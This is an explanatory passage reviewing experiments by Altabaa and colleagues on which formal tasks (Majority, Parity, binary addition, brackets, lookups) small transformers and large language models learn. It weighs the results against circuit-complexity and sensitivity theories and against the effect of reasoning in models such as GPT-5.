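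### Majority and binary addition

Small transformers learned Majority at every size tested, and those trained on short strings also succeeded on longer ones. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a good model of attention must let it average over many positions, as softmax does. However, strings of 256 bits are too short to show that softmax attention can compute functions outside AC0 at fixed precision.

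The experiments also use a looser criterion for success than circuit theory, which requires a circuit family to be correct on every input. At 256 bits, a score of 90 percent on Majority means classifying about 95 percent of random strings correctly.

Binary addition is in AC0, by carry lookahead, but the transformers learned it only for short numbers. They failed on longer ones even though they wrote the sum one bit at a time and so had several passes to compute it. For larger numbers, accuracy improved with more training data and varied widely between runs, which suggests that the obstacle is learning. Altabaa and colleagues also cite work that got transformers to add by changing the position encoding.

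Part of the difficulty comes from the scoring, which counts an answer only if every bit is right. The sum of two 256-bit numbers has 257 bits, so if errors were independent, a model would need to get about 99.96 percent of the bits right to score 90 percent. A similar error rate would hardly affect the score on a task with a one-bit answer.

Transformers also failed at another task in AC0 until the training changed. The model had to say whether a given edge was in a list of a graph's edges. A layer of comparisons and an OR gate can do this, but the transformers failed even on graphs with eight nodes. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled each edge according to whether it matched. The transformers now solved the task at every size except 128 nodes, where the best run scored 87 percent. One configuration trained on graphs with at most 32 nodes also worked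 on graphs with 256. The researchers made both changes together, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

The transformers also had trouble chaining lookups. In 2-hop induction, the model repeats the step of 1-hop induction from the position it has just reached. The transformers learned this only at size 8 and never learned the 3-hop version. Both tasks are in AC0, so a circuit bound doesn't explain either failure.

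The first two experiments gave different results on brackets. With one kind of bracket and no limit on depth, the four-layer transformers succeeded only up to 64 pairs. In the length test, however, one network trained on up to 32 pairs worked at all sizes up to 256. This language is outside AC0, but C-RASP can recognise it by comparing two counts. The successful network had no position encoding, only a special token at the start. It was the only success among 135 runs, five for each of 27 combinations of size and encoding. Its success shows that training can find suitable weights, but a search with a single encoding might easily have suggested otherwise.

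The best positional encoding depended on the task. Models with sinusoidal encodings generalized to longer inputs on a version of Index with a limited range of positions, while relative encodings worked for 1-hop induction. Circuit classes don't capture these differences, because a circuit can have any position information built into its wiring.

### Parity and the sensitivity explanation

Models failed to learn parity in all three experiments, as AC0 would predict, but the details suggest a different cause. In the first experiment, the transformers failed even at eight bits. Only 256 strings have that length, so the training set of 65,536 examples contained each about 256 times. The five runs scored between 49.7 and 59.1 percent on these training examples, close to guessing.

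The networks failed to fit their training data. A limit on what the architecture can express cannot explain this, since Chiang and Cholak's hand-set weights compute Parity at every length. The failure points to a problem with optimisation.

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offered an explanation of this kind in 2024, which Altabaa and colleagues include as the sensitivity theory. According to Hahn and Rofin, a transformer that computes a function with high average sensitivity, such as Parity, must also be very sensitive to small changes in its weights. Any weights that solve the task therefore sit in a narrow, isolated dip in the training loss that gradient descent is unlikely to find. This fits Chiang and Cholak's observation that the error oscillates rapidly near their solution.

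The theory classifies a function as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to n, which is true of Parity but not Majority. Neither function is in AC0, so sensitivity matches the training results on these two tasks better than AC0 membership does. The theory also concerns what training finds, which is what the experiments measure.

But sensitivity doesn't explain the trouble with binary addition. Nor does it explain why the transformers failed to learn the parity of two or three bits whose positions the input specifies, since few of the bits in the list can affect the answer. When the relevant positions were the same in every example, training could succeed, but at each size from 64 bits upwards, at most one of 25 runs succeeded.

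A further difficulty is that Liu and colleagues' transformers learned Parity on strings of 100 bits, where the last label has an average sensitivity of 100. The main difference from Altabaa and colleagues' experiment is that these models received a label after every bit, not just the final answer. The early labels depend on very few bits and presumably give training an easier place to start. If so, how hard a task is to learn depends on the labels given during training as well as on the function.

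The criterion is also asymptotic, like the circuit classes. It describes how sensitivity grows with n, not the length at which training should begin to fail, so the failure at eight bits goes beyond what it predicts.

### Language models with and without reasoning

The language models in the third experiment were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest, GPT-5.4 mini, dates from March 2026, so the results may not hold for later models. With reasoning turned off, the models were reliable at size 128 only when checking whether all the bits in a list are ones (or whether any is) and whether a graph contains a given edge. They had some success on Majority and Index with short inputs.

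These failures give little evidence about what the architecture can express, because small transformers trained from scratch learned both Majority and Index at sizes up to 256. The language models did solve the edge task, which the small transformers learned only with extra labels.

The two groups also received different inputs. For Index, the small transformers had a separate token for each possible position. The language models read a row of letters and a question such as "Which letter is at position 8?", so they had to work out the numbering themselves. Altabaa and colleagues list tokenisation and training data among the factors that theories of the architecture leave out.

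With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including Parity, Majority and deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one version of a task that combines several lookups. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure on bracket matching to the answer format, which requires listing every symbol that could legally come next after each part of the string. On addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens in 3 to 25 percent of its answers, depending on the format. Excluding these answers would raise accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes, but addition would still count as hard.

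The improvement with reasoning agrees with the theorems about chain of thought. But GPT-5 also improved on Index, where a single pass is enough, so some of the gap between the two modes must come from what these models have learned to do without writing out their reasoning. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much sequential computation a task needs.
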